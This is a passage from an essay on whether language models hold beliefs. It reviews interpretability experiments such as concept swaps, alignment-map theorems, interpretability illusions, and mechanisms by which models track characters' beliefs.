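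The researchers used J to derive one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging is meant to remove directions that lead to the word in only one context. To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how much of an activation lay along each of the two directions, exchanged the amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Unlike the directions in distributed alignment search, these were not trained to make the swaps succeed.

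In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and then named it. Before it answered, its activations pointed to "Soccer", but when researchers swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, it said "Rugby". The researchers had defined these directions by their effects on what the model says, so a result like this was to be expected. They therefore also used another method to find the overall activation pattern for each concept, and split that pattern into a part made up of a few word directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap of the remainder.

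The test of the second criterion used instructions instead of swaps. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared among its activations at words unrelated to fruit. The model represented a topic most when told to think about it, less when told to ignore it, and least when the topic was not mentioned.

To test reasoning, the researchers used prompts with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts, such swaps made the new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The animal swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the numbers themselves. This is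 evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", since both kinds of swap should then take effect at the same depth.

The test of the fourth criterion comes closest to what Evans demanded of a belief. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations for several questions, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. As Anthropic points out, if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit could have changed at most one answer. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded (40%), and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures occurred where the original concept had shown up only weakly. Number swaps failed especially often, and it is unclear whether the model handles small numbers in some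 other way or the method had the wrong directions for them.

For the last criterion, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed answers that required naming or reasoning about the language, but it had little effect on the other two tasks. "Spanish" was equally easy to read from the activations in all the tasks, so a probe would have given the same result for each, although the model used that information in only some of them.

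The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy dropped to near zero on questions with an unstated middle step but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

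### From a workspace to a belief

After the swap, the model behaves only partly as if it believed the passage was in French. It answers that the language is French and draws conclusions from that, but it also continues the passage in Spanish and detects French sentences as intrusions, which we would not expect from a reader who thought the whole passage was French. For a dispositionalist, this is a mixed case, like a person who sincerely says one thing and habitually acts on another. A representationalist could say that the model has two representations of the language and the swap changed only one. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that one state has part of a belief's role, because changing it changes the model's answers about the language and the conclusions it draws from them.

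The Jacobian lens, too, reads out single words. Finding "Thursday" and "meeting" together in a model's activations would not show what proposition the model represents or what attitude it takes toward it, as with Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans". Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely, partly because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. The lens is still a good way to find out whether a concept is available for many purposes, as the content of a belief should be.

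Anthropic invited outside scientists to comment on the results. Two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory responded in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They call the swaps an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists", and list parts of the role that the first draft had not tested. One is that in people, information tends to enter the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. To test for this in the model, Gurnee and colleagues gave it inputs halfway between two country names. The early layers reflected the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. Because the claim relied on a theory of the role, critics could say in advance what would count against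 it.

The commentary also bears on multiple realisability. Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas Claude's workspace, if it is one, consists of patterns spread over units that also do other work. They consider these details important for neuroscience but "largely irrelevant" to whether a machine can do the same kind of processing. Anthropic was studying its own models, so independent replication matters. In the same volume, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an openly available model.

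### Does internal access make up for thin behaviour?

Researchers doing all this work hope that looking inside a model can compensate for how little its behaviour reveals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that economists can learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but add that we have perfect access to their internals. They therefore expect the question of belief to be easier for representationalists, who can look for the right state, than for interpretationists, who have to rely on what the system does.

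Models now show a wider range of behaviour than they did when Goldstein and Levinstein first wrote. Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models' choices about bets even though the stakes were only points. In their 2026 version, Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. An agent's beliefs about the code are a natural explanation for this behaviour, although Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these agents' goals, that each session usually starts from nothing, and that an agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions.

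Researchers can record every number in a network and still not know what any of them does. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves doubt whether the use condition holds, saying it isn't clear that a language model's internal representations play the right role in producing behaviour to count as beliefs or desires. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, and they question whether a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another can be a belief.

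The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues partly address this doubt, because the same edit often had the right effect on quite different questions. But the swaps failed in more than half of the trials at normal strength, and those trials did not test whether rewording a question would change the result.

Sensitivity to wording could arise because the state itself changes, or because the state stays the same while its influence on the output changes. Outputs alone can't distinguish these causes, but a tester can do so by reading the state under each wording and then editing it. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to study how models represent other people's beliefs, such as Priya's mistaken belief that the meeting is still on Tuesday. It found that larger models and models with further training represent such beliefs better, and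 that the representations are not just by-products of accidental correlations. But the representations were also brittle when the prompt varied, which suggests that the state itself changes with the wording. Editing the activations could correct the model's wrong inferences, so the states were affecting its answers.

The tester could do the same for the model's own view of the meeting by asking for the schedule in ten different wordings and checking whether the state for the day is the same each time. If it is, and swapping in Friday's state changes the schedule under only six of the wordings, the model represents the day reliably but uses that representation unreliably. If the state itself varies, the model may have no stable belief about the meeting across those wordings, even if a probe is accurate on any one of them.

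## Can a model pass an intervention test without having the state it tests for?

In distributed alignment search, the tester adjusts an alignment map until the swaps succeed. If the map is flexible enough, they can succeed even in an untrained network that cannot do the task. A successful swap found this way therefore does not by itself show that the swapped state carries some information and that the network uses it.

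### A theorem about alignment maps

An alignment map φ rewrites the activations h at a layer as another list of numbers of the same length. It has to be a bijection, which means that every list corresponds to exactly one setting of the activations. The tester assigns some positions in the list to a variable P, fills them with the numbers from the source input, and translates the result back into activations:

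h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the numbers for P taken from φ(h_source))

In distributed alignment search, φ is linear: it only rotates the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if φ can be any bijection at all. They prove that for any algorithm and any network that meet certain conditions,

∃φ ∀b ∀s: Network(b, with φ's numbers for P from s) = Algorithm(b, with P from s)

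In words, there is always a map that gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The same is true if the algorithm has several variables and the tester swaps more than one at a time. Two of the conditions do most of the work:

- **Input-injectivity.** Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer (if x ≠ x′, then h(x) ≠ h(x′)), so the network never loses information about what it has read.
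- **Output-surjectivity.** At every layer, and for every possible output y, there is some setting of the activations from which the later layers would produce y as the clear favourite.

The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can, that the network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, and that it does the task correctly without intervention. Most of the theorem's assumptions are easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is almost certain to be injective, ignoring rounding, and argue that language models can in practice produce every token in their vocabulary.

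The equality task shows why the proof works. The base input was (star, star, circle, square) and the source was (moon, cross, heart, heart). If P records whether the first pair is equal, the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. One can build a map that makes any injective and surjective network agree:

1. Let φ rewrite the activations for each input as a list in which every number, by itself, identifies that input. This is possible because no two inputs have the same activations.
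2. Assign one position in the list to P. The number there identifies the whole input, so it also settles whether the first pair is equal.
3. Carry out the swap. The list now has the source's number in P's position and the base's numbers everywhere else. No input produces this list by itself, so nothing has yet determined which activations it stands for.
4. Choose them. The algorithm's answer is "yes", so let φ⁻¹ turn the list into some activations from which the network outputs "yes". Surjectivity guarantees that there are some.
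5. Do the same for every other pair of inputs, using new activations each time so that φ remains a bijection. They cannot run out, because each output has uncountably many activations that lead to it and there are only countably many pairs.

The network never has to compare the two stars, because the map contains the answer for each pair of inputs, much as Block's machine contains a reply for each conversation.

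### Success in untrained networks

Nobody could write out such a map for a real model, and the proof doesn't show that a search would find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ and measured IIA on examples they had not used for training.

The first experiments used small networks for the equality task. With linear maps and a trained network, IIA fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With a complex map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so this apparent clue to how the network works disappeared. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights, on a test in which a useless state can score 50%.

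The language models were four Pythia models, which are openly available with copies saved during training. Their task was indirect object identification. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should predict "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and a swap that changes this variable should change the predicted name. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with a complex map, IIA was 100% for all four models before any training. After training, the search still aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models, which cannot do the task, but less accurately than before training.

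This goes further than the theorem, which assumes the network does the task. It is possible because IIA is measured only on runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can set the activations to whatever values make the network output the right name.

The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps of training. An eight-layer map gave almost perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. Simpler maps were therefore enough as the model learned, which suggests that training made the information easier to extract. A tester who reported only the eight-layer result would have missed this change.

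One failure also shows how far the theorem is from practice. One algorithm for the equality task simply stores the first object, and its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the complex map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on the training set. A map of limited size cannot memorise unlimited answers, so a tester can use more examples to make it harder for a map to pass by memorising.

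### The rock that implements every program

Philosophers had already met a version of this problem. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. His proof covers machines without inputs or outputs. Suppose that an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly, so over four minutes it passes through four physical states, r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match the program's structure. Putnam was arguing against functionalism, because if a rock has every functional organisation, having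 the right one can't be what gives a person beliefs.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's rock matches only a single run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to behave correctly in circumstances that never arose, and nothing about the rock ensures that it would. For example, it would have to move from state A to state B no matter what had put it in A.

Interchange interventions test for this kind of counterfactual structure, because they put the network into states that the base input would not have produced. Putnam's rock would fail such a test. But the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof passes it for every input and every swap, because whoever builds the map can take into account what the network would output from any activations. Requiring counterfactual structure therefore does not rule out the untrained network.

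Chalmers had noticed a similar loophole. If an object reliably keeps a record of all its inputs and gives the right outputs, one can define each state of the automaton as a long list of possible records, and all the counterfactuals will be true. An injective network keeps such a record. To close the loophole, he required the computation's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

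If the parts of a network are its individual units, this requirement excludes the map in the proof. But it also excludes many genuine representations, such as the representation of P in the earlier two-unit network, which was the sum of the units and not either one alone. So Chalmers's reply applies here only if we can say which combinations of units count as parts. A functionalist needs some such restriction, because without one every injective network would have the functional organisation of a believer.

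### A linear swap that misleads

Allowing only linear combinations blocks the construction in the proof. However, a linear swap can succeed for another reason, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The number reaches the output through h₃. The first unit varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Now suppose that the base input is 1, the source is 5, and the tester swaps only the sum of h₁ and h₂, keeping their difference and h₃ fixed. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so each of the two units goes up by 2:

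h_new = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The swap uses the variation in a unit that no later part of the model uses to activate another unit that is normally silent. The output is therefore what the tester would expect if the sum of h₁ and h₂ carried the number to the output, although it normally does not.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on the task with two names. They examined a group of units that earlier researchers had not found to play a significant part in how the model does the task. Distributed alignment search still found a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names. Swapping activations along this direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in log-odds. But replacing the whole group's activations slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers removed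 the part of the direction that later components cannot read, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed this check, because swapping along it still reversed the model's preference on average after they removed the unread part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations normally vary in ways that later components ignore, so a good direction is likely to have an unread part, and they argue that the check can therefore reject good explanations. For example, they calculate that removing the unread part of h₃ in the copying network reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8.

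This result depends on whether the vector is rescaled after the unread part is removed. The removal shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues do not scale it back to length 1, although they say that doing so would strengthen their point. A full swap along a direction requires the rescaling, and with it the output is 5 and h₃ passes the check. But the misleading direction then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that can affect that output. The copying network shows how a swap can mislead, but it is too simple to show whether the check works.

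Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The misleading swap in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. A preference can shrink by half without changing any answers, as when a probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer. That is a good reason to study small effects, but a tester who relied on IIA would not have mistaken this swap for a success.

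In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that success on this test shows only that some direction can make the model give the source's answer. They recommend learning a direction from many examples and testing it on others.

### Making the tests harder to pass

Sutter and colleagues found some evidence in favour of linear maps by testing networks whose algorithm they knew in advance. They took a logical task that two algorithms can solve and trained a small network to represent the intermediate steps of one of them. With a linear map, IIA was about 100% for that algorithm and 75% for the other. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, IIA was about 100% for the second and 65% for the first. With a complex map, both algorithms scored close to 100%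 in both networks, so the test could no longer identify which algorithm each network had been trained on.

Linear maps should also be informative about what a network uses, because a transformer's components read the residual stream by multiplying it by matrices. A later component can therefore use linearly encoded information immediately. A model can't use information that takes an eight-layer map to extract unless it performs a comparable computation. This argument only partly justifies relying on linear maps, because later layers are not linear as a whole and might do some decoding themselves. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively more convincing but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. They also found that even a linear map sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so the map may have been learning some of the task.

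A linear restriction can also miss representations that the model does have. Sutter and colleagues cite research finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A tester who looked for the meeting's day along a single direction would find only part of this, because a circle needs two dimensions. Swapping a whole plane would work and is still linear, but other representations may not fit into any convenient subspace. The "dilemma" in their title is that a tester who allows only linear maps may miss such representations, while one who allows all maps will find whatever they look for.

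Testing on new inputs helps if they differ from the training inputs in the details the map could have relied on. The perfect results in untrained language models came from new sentences that reused names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a complex map still scored 100% and a linear one did reasonably well. It seems that the map for the untrained model had depended on particular names, while the trained model had something more general for the map to find. In the meeting example, the tester could learn the map from announcements about planning meetings and test it on dental appointments and train times.

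A tester can also run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If a map scores 80% on both the trained network and the untrained copy, the score is no evidence that training produced the state. This comparison can show that the map itself produces the score, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe. A normally silent direction can change a trained model's answer because the later layers have learned to respond to it, which the layers of an untrained copy have not.

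The remaining remedy is to test several parts of a belief's role at once, such as the answer, the schedule and the deadline for the slides. But the theorem applies to an algorithm that covers all three just as it applies to one that covers only the answer, so a map could fit all three even if the model lacks the belief. If the tester uses every condition to fit the map, extra conditions make such a map harder to find but don't rule it out. They help much more if the tester holds some of them back, for example by fitting the map to the day alone and then testing it on the deadline, as suggested earlier.

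The experiments on Claude's workspace come close to this, since Gurnee and colleagues did not fit their word directions to the swaps. Many of the swaps failed, which is some reassurance that the method could not produce success by itself.

### From a passed test to a belief

Even with a good map, the conclusion has to match the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models using a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. Evidence at one level does not by itself support claims at a higher one. Applied to the meeting, the levels are:

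- **Observation.** A probe reads "Thursday" from the activations. The tester can say that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.
- **Intervention.** Swapping in a state from a Friday announcement makes the model answer "Friday" in most test conversations. The tester can say that this change has this effect on average in conversations like those, but not that it would have the same effect in very different ones.
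- **Counterfactual.** In one particular conversation, the model wrote "Thursday" and would have written "Friday" if the state had been different. To support this, the tester needs to know what would have stayed the same.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions or carefully controlled data. Part of this difficulty doesn't apply to a language model, because a tester can rerun the same conversation with the same random choices and change only the state. It is harder to decide which change to the activations counts as changing that state. The tester wants to know what the model would have written if it had represented the meeting as being on Friday, and an alignment map is a hypothesis about what the activations would have been in that case. If the map is wrong, the tester has measured the effect of some other change.

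Joshi and colleagues also warn that a successful swap does not show that the model needs the state, since another pathway might produce the same answer without it. Likewise, pushing a model's activations in some direction may make it more polite or more likely to refuse requests without showing that it has an internal variable for politeness or refusal. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take about half the claims to say more than the evidence supported. The researchers themselves chose which words signal each level of claim, and they attribute the mismatch partly to the field's unsettled vocabulary, so the study is better evidence of ambiguous writing than of mistaken results.

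Suppose a tester learns a linear map using only the question about the day. Suppose also that the same swap shifts the schedule and the deadline in conversations about new events, and that the procedure fails on an untrained copy of the model. The map itself is then very unlikely to have produced the success. The tester has good evidence that the model represents the day in a form its later layers can use, and that this representation has several of the effects a belief about the meeting should have.

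The inference assumes that the model encodes the day in a way that a linear map can separate from everything else. If it doesn't, the test may fail even though the model represents the day, so failure is weaker evidence against a belief than success is for one. Success doesn't show that the model believes the meeting is on Thursday, since the same swap would probably work on a model that was only supposing it. To attribute a belief, the tester also has to show that the state guides the real schedule and changes when the model receives evidence that the meeting has moved.

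## What does finding the mechanism add?

A tester can show that swapping one state changes the answer, the schedule and the deadline without learning how the model derives them from the announcement. Researchers have traced much of this process for one kind of task, in which a model reads a short story and says what a character believes. Priya, who missed the announcement and still expects a Tuesday meeting, is such a character. The best-understood mechanisms therefore concern beliefs that models attribute to other people, and connecting them to what a model itself believes requires further argument.

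### Bob, Carla and two drinks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote a set of stories called CausalToM, in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one character believes is in one of the containers. Its instructions explain that characters have beliefs only about what they have done or seen, so if neither can see the other, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". Other versions of the story state who can observe whom. The stories are deliberately simple because changing one detail of a richer story can make the rest incoherent. For example, a story about a flood stops making sense if the gate that releases the water stays shut.

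Of the fifteen models that Prakash and colleagues tried, only three were right more than 80% of the time both with and without statements about who could see whom. They studied the mechanism in those three:

| Model | Nobody sees anybody | Story says who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

The models solve the task with what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a small piece of reference information. It stores one copy, the address, beside the payload, which is content that a later question may require. It places the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. When an attention head at the later token finds an address that matches the pointer, it retrieves the payload. Libraries use a similar method when they put the same shelf mark on a reader's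 slip and a book's spine.

The references in these stories are ordering identifiers, which record only whether something is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains:

1. While reading the story, the model copies the identifiers for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee". Together they form the address "second character, second object". The payload beside it is coffee's own identifier, "second drink".
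2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model brings their identifiers to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". They now form a pointer.
3. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model fetches "second drink".
4. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" itself serves as a pointer. It matches the same identifier at "coffee", and the model fetches the word.

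If the question pairs Bob with the cup, the pointer is "first character, second object". Neither drink has that address, so the model finds no match and answers "unknown".

A model reads the story before it sees the question, and it can't work out every possible answer in advance. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a good solution is to leave labelled information in place and retrieve it on demand, though fetching a reference and then using it to fetch a word may seem wasteful.

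### A pointer and its payload predict different answers

The evidence for this account comes from interchange interventions, and the most striking one tests the answer lookback. In the original story the answer is "coffee". The second story reverses the order, so that Carla fills the cup first, and it replaces both drinks with new ones. Its answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the final colon from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. What should happen depends on how far the model has got:

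| Layers of Llama-3-70B | What the copied activations should hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | The pointer, "first drink" | Beer |
| After 56 | The payload, the word "tea" | Tea |

Both predictions held, the second in all 80 pairs of stories. "Beer" is the more informative result because it is the wrong answer to the original question and the word doesn't occur in the second story. It makes sense only if the copied activations mean "first drink" and later layers retrieve the first drink from the story the model is processing. The researchers got the same result whether they swapped the whole activation at the colon or only a selected part of it. Swapping the whole activation requires no alignment map, so the result can't be due to a map that could fit anything.

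The account also predicts when an intervention should leave the answer unchanged. The address and the pointer are both copies of the identifiers at the characters and containers. Exchanging those identifiers should change both copies in the same way, so they should still match. The answer did usually stay the same. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer switched to the other drink.

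If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a *visibility lookback*, in which the sentence about observing gets an identifier that the model uses at later tokens to retrieve something about Carla. They copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone but both together did, as one would expect if an address and a pointer have to match. The lookback may retrieve Carla's identifier, but this is less certain because in a story with two characters, "Carla" and "the one who isn't Bob" pick out the same person.

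### One slot for what Anna believes and what is real

In Priya's case, a model also has to keep her belief separate from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Each text contains two colours, so the model has to choose between them, and their order is random, so always choosing the last one won't work.

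Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find directions that control which colour the model gives when the question is about Anna, and then made swaps along the same directions when the question was about reality. The swaps had 87 to 95% of their full effect in three models, compared with 3% for random directions. They should have had little effect if the directions were specific to Anna's belief. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model has a general "value slot" for the colour, which does not mark whether the colour is believed or real.

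The mark is at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. To find it, they took a text in which someone has a belief about a different object of a different colour, such as a green bowl, and copied part of its activations into the last token of a question about the cup. The model should answer "green" if the copied part contained a colour, and "blue", Anna's colour for the cup, if it only selected whose version to report. The model gave Anna's colour every time. A separate router did the same for reality, and exchanging the two routers recovered at most 16% of the effect in the three main models. Before the replications outside the Qwen family, the researchers had decided to count the routers as separate if this figure was under 30%.

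Steele and colleagues also removed each router from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to zero on Anna's belief and from 100% to 2% on reality. Removing random directions made almost no difference. The ablation matters because a swap can work through directions that a model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed. The ablation also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, although that model started at only 60% on belief and 77% on reality. A secondary control failed on the Qwen models, apparently because the texts used for copying put the models' activations slightly outside the normal range.

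In one of the models, a probe at the colour's own token identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about Anna or the one about reality. So the information is present at that token, but the directions that control the colour don't carry it. Someone who relied on the probe could easily have concluded that the model labels "blue" as a belief and uses that label to answer.

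The router also handles contexts other than belief. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han applied directions learned on one kind of context to others, including beliefs, paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models. So the models seem to use much the same machinery for "if things were different, the cup would be blue" as for "Anna believes the cup is blue". This helps explain how models keep contexts apart, but a tester can't use it to determine whether a model believes something or is only supposing it.

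### Belief heads

The third account names particular attention heads. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about neural networks, runs experiments and checks the results, while people set the goals. One of its projects compared three kinds of question:

- World knowledge: where is the 2026 World Cup final?
- "Personal belief": James believes that it is in Los Angeles. Where is it in reality?
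- Attributed belief: James believes that it is in Los Angeles. Where does James think it is?

The right answers are New Jersey, New Jersey and Los Angeles. Mechanist ranked the heads by how much small changes to their weights would affect the right answer, left out those that mattered for plain factual questions, and tested the rest by switching them off. The clearest results came from Pythia-1B, a small open model, which had to choose between two answers:

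| Heads switched off | Attributed belief | "Personal belief" |
|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 4 | 86% → 34% | Still 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | Rose to 100% | 78% → 21% |

The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed in either case. For comparison, Mechanist switched off 20 random sets of the same number of heads and 20 random sets of the same number of weights, which also made little difference. It found similar heads in OLMo-1B. In the larger Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, the heads for "personal belief" were more scattered, so it took the 25 highest-ranked ones.

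These controls show that the heads matter for the task, but it is less clear that the task is about belief. The attributed-belief prompt mentions only one city, so a model can answer it by copying. Steele and colleagues found that a model with three billion parameters scored 94% on a false-belief question when the text contained one colour, but only 28% when it contained two. The head in layer 4 might therefore be part of a general mechanism for repeating what the text says, and the other three might suppress that mechanism. With those three switched off, Pythia-1B gave James's answer every time when asked what he thought, and 79% of the time even when asked about reality. During training, the model learned to report attributed beliefs early and to resist them much more slowly, which would also fit this reading.

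### How the three accounts fit together

The first two accounts fit together fairly well. In both, the information stays where it appeared in the text, and the question determines what the model retrieves. But an ordering identifier explains how the model distinguishes Bob from Carla, while a router explains how it distinguishes what Anna believes from what is real. A model that reads about the meeting, Priya, and a colleague who has heard the news would need to make both distinctions.

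Steele and colleagues think that a model uses the lookback to fill the value slot when it has to infer a belief from what a character saw. Their evidence is that when they changed which of two painters a character had watched, the inferred belief switched to the other painter's colour in 99% of cases. A belief that the text stated outright almost never changed when they added a similar clause. They also suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but to find out, they would have to intervene on how attention heads match pointers to addresses.

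The belief heads are harder to relate to the earlier findings. In the first two studies both possible answers are in the text, whereas Mechanist's model has to recall New Jersey from its training. The heads that protect that memory may be unrelated to the reality router, which chooses between two statements in the prompt. Both studies find that answering about a person and answering about the world depend on partly separate components, but this agreement is rather loose because they used different prompts and mostly different sizes of model.

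### The model's own view of the meeting

None of these studies sets out to show that a model has beliefs. Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether their states meet the philosophical conditions for belief. When no character can see another, the lookback the model uses to answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" would presumably also let it answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" The lookback retrieves information from a text, which doesn't require either Bob or the model to believe anything.

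The reality router seems more relevant to the model's own beliefs, but in these experiments "reality" is whatever the text presents as real. A model that reads a novel should be able to distinguish what the detective thinks from what happened in the novel, without believing any of it. Mechanist's "personal belief" questions come closer to testing the model's own beliefs, because they test whether it keeps to something it learned when it reads that someone disagrees. But they test only one answer, and they mark the question with the words "in reality". Mechanist also tested a version in which James's sentence became "I believe". The right answer to what "I" think was then the stated falsehood, so the model had to report the belief of "I" as it would any other person's.

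The studies do give a better idea of where to look. If a model has a belief about the meeting, the belief may consist of separate parts rather than a single state that means "I believe that it is on Thursday". The token "Thursday" could hold a value that is neutral about who believes it, and the model could treat that value as true only because, when it writes the schedule, it retrieves the version that the text presents as real. Steele and colleagues found that a prompt with no marker, such as "The cup is", usually gets the real colour. A tester could remove the reality router while the model is writing the schedule. If the model then puts the meeting on Tuesday, when Priya expects it, the router is part of what makes the model act on "Thursday". That result would be much more relevant to belief than another question about a cup's colour, though the tester would still need to rule out supposition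 and role-play.

### Catching shortcuts and predicting mistakes

One reason to find the mechanism after a state has passed a good causal-role test is to check that the model isn't passing by some shortcut. If a model answered questions about Bob and Carla from memorised stories, there would be no reason for activations from a story about tea to make it say "beer". Finding the mechanism can also reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated. Tests that don't look inside the model can catch shortcuts too, as the texts with two colours did, but only if someone has thought of the shortcut first.

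A mechanism also predicts what kinds of mistake a model will make. If the model uses ordering identifiers, a failed lookback should tend to produce the other drink in the story rather than a random one, and stories in which one character refills several containers should be especially hard. Prakash and colleagues studied only stories that the models had answered correctly, so we don't yet know how many real mistakes arise this way. The router account predicts that a model which loses track of Priya's perspective will answer Thursday, since reality is the default. Some behaviour of commercial models fits this, though nobody outside the companies that make them can check whether the cause is the same. On a multiple-choice test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost always right about reality after reading about someone else's false belief, but right about the belief only 55% of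 the time. GPT-5.4 scored 49% on the belief and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%.

Some failures concern the role of belief more directly. In the companion paper by Steele and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B was given the colour of an object and a rule that Anna gets blue and green things and Ben gets red and brown ones. Directions trained to change the reported colour always did so but never changed who received the object. Directions trained to change the recipient also worked every time, but they changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in a second model, where the colour directions changed the recipient about half the time.

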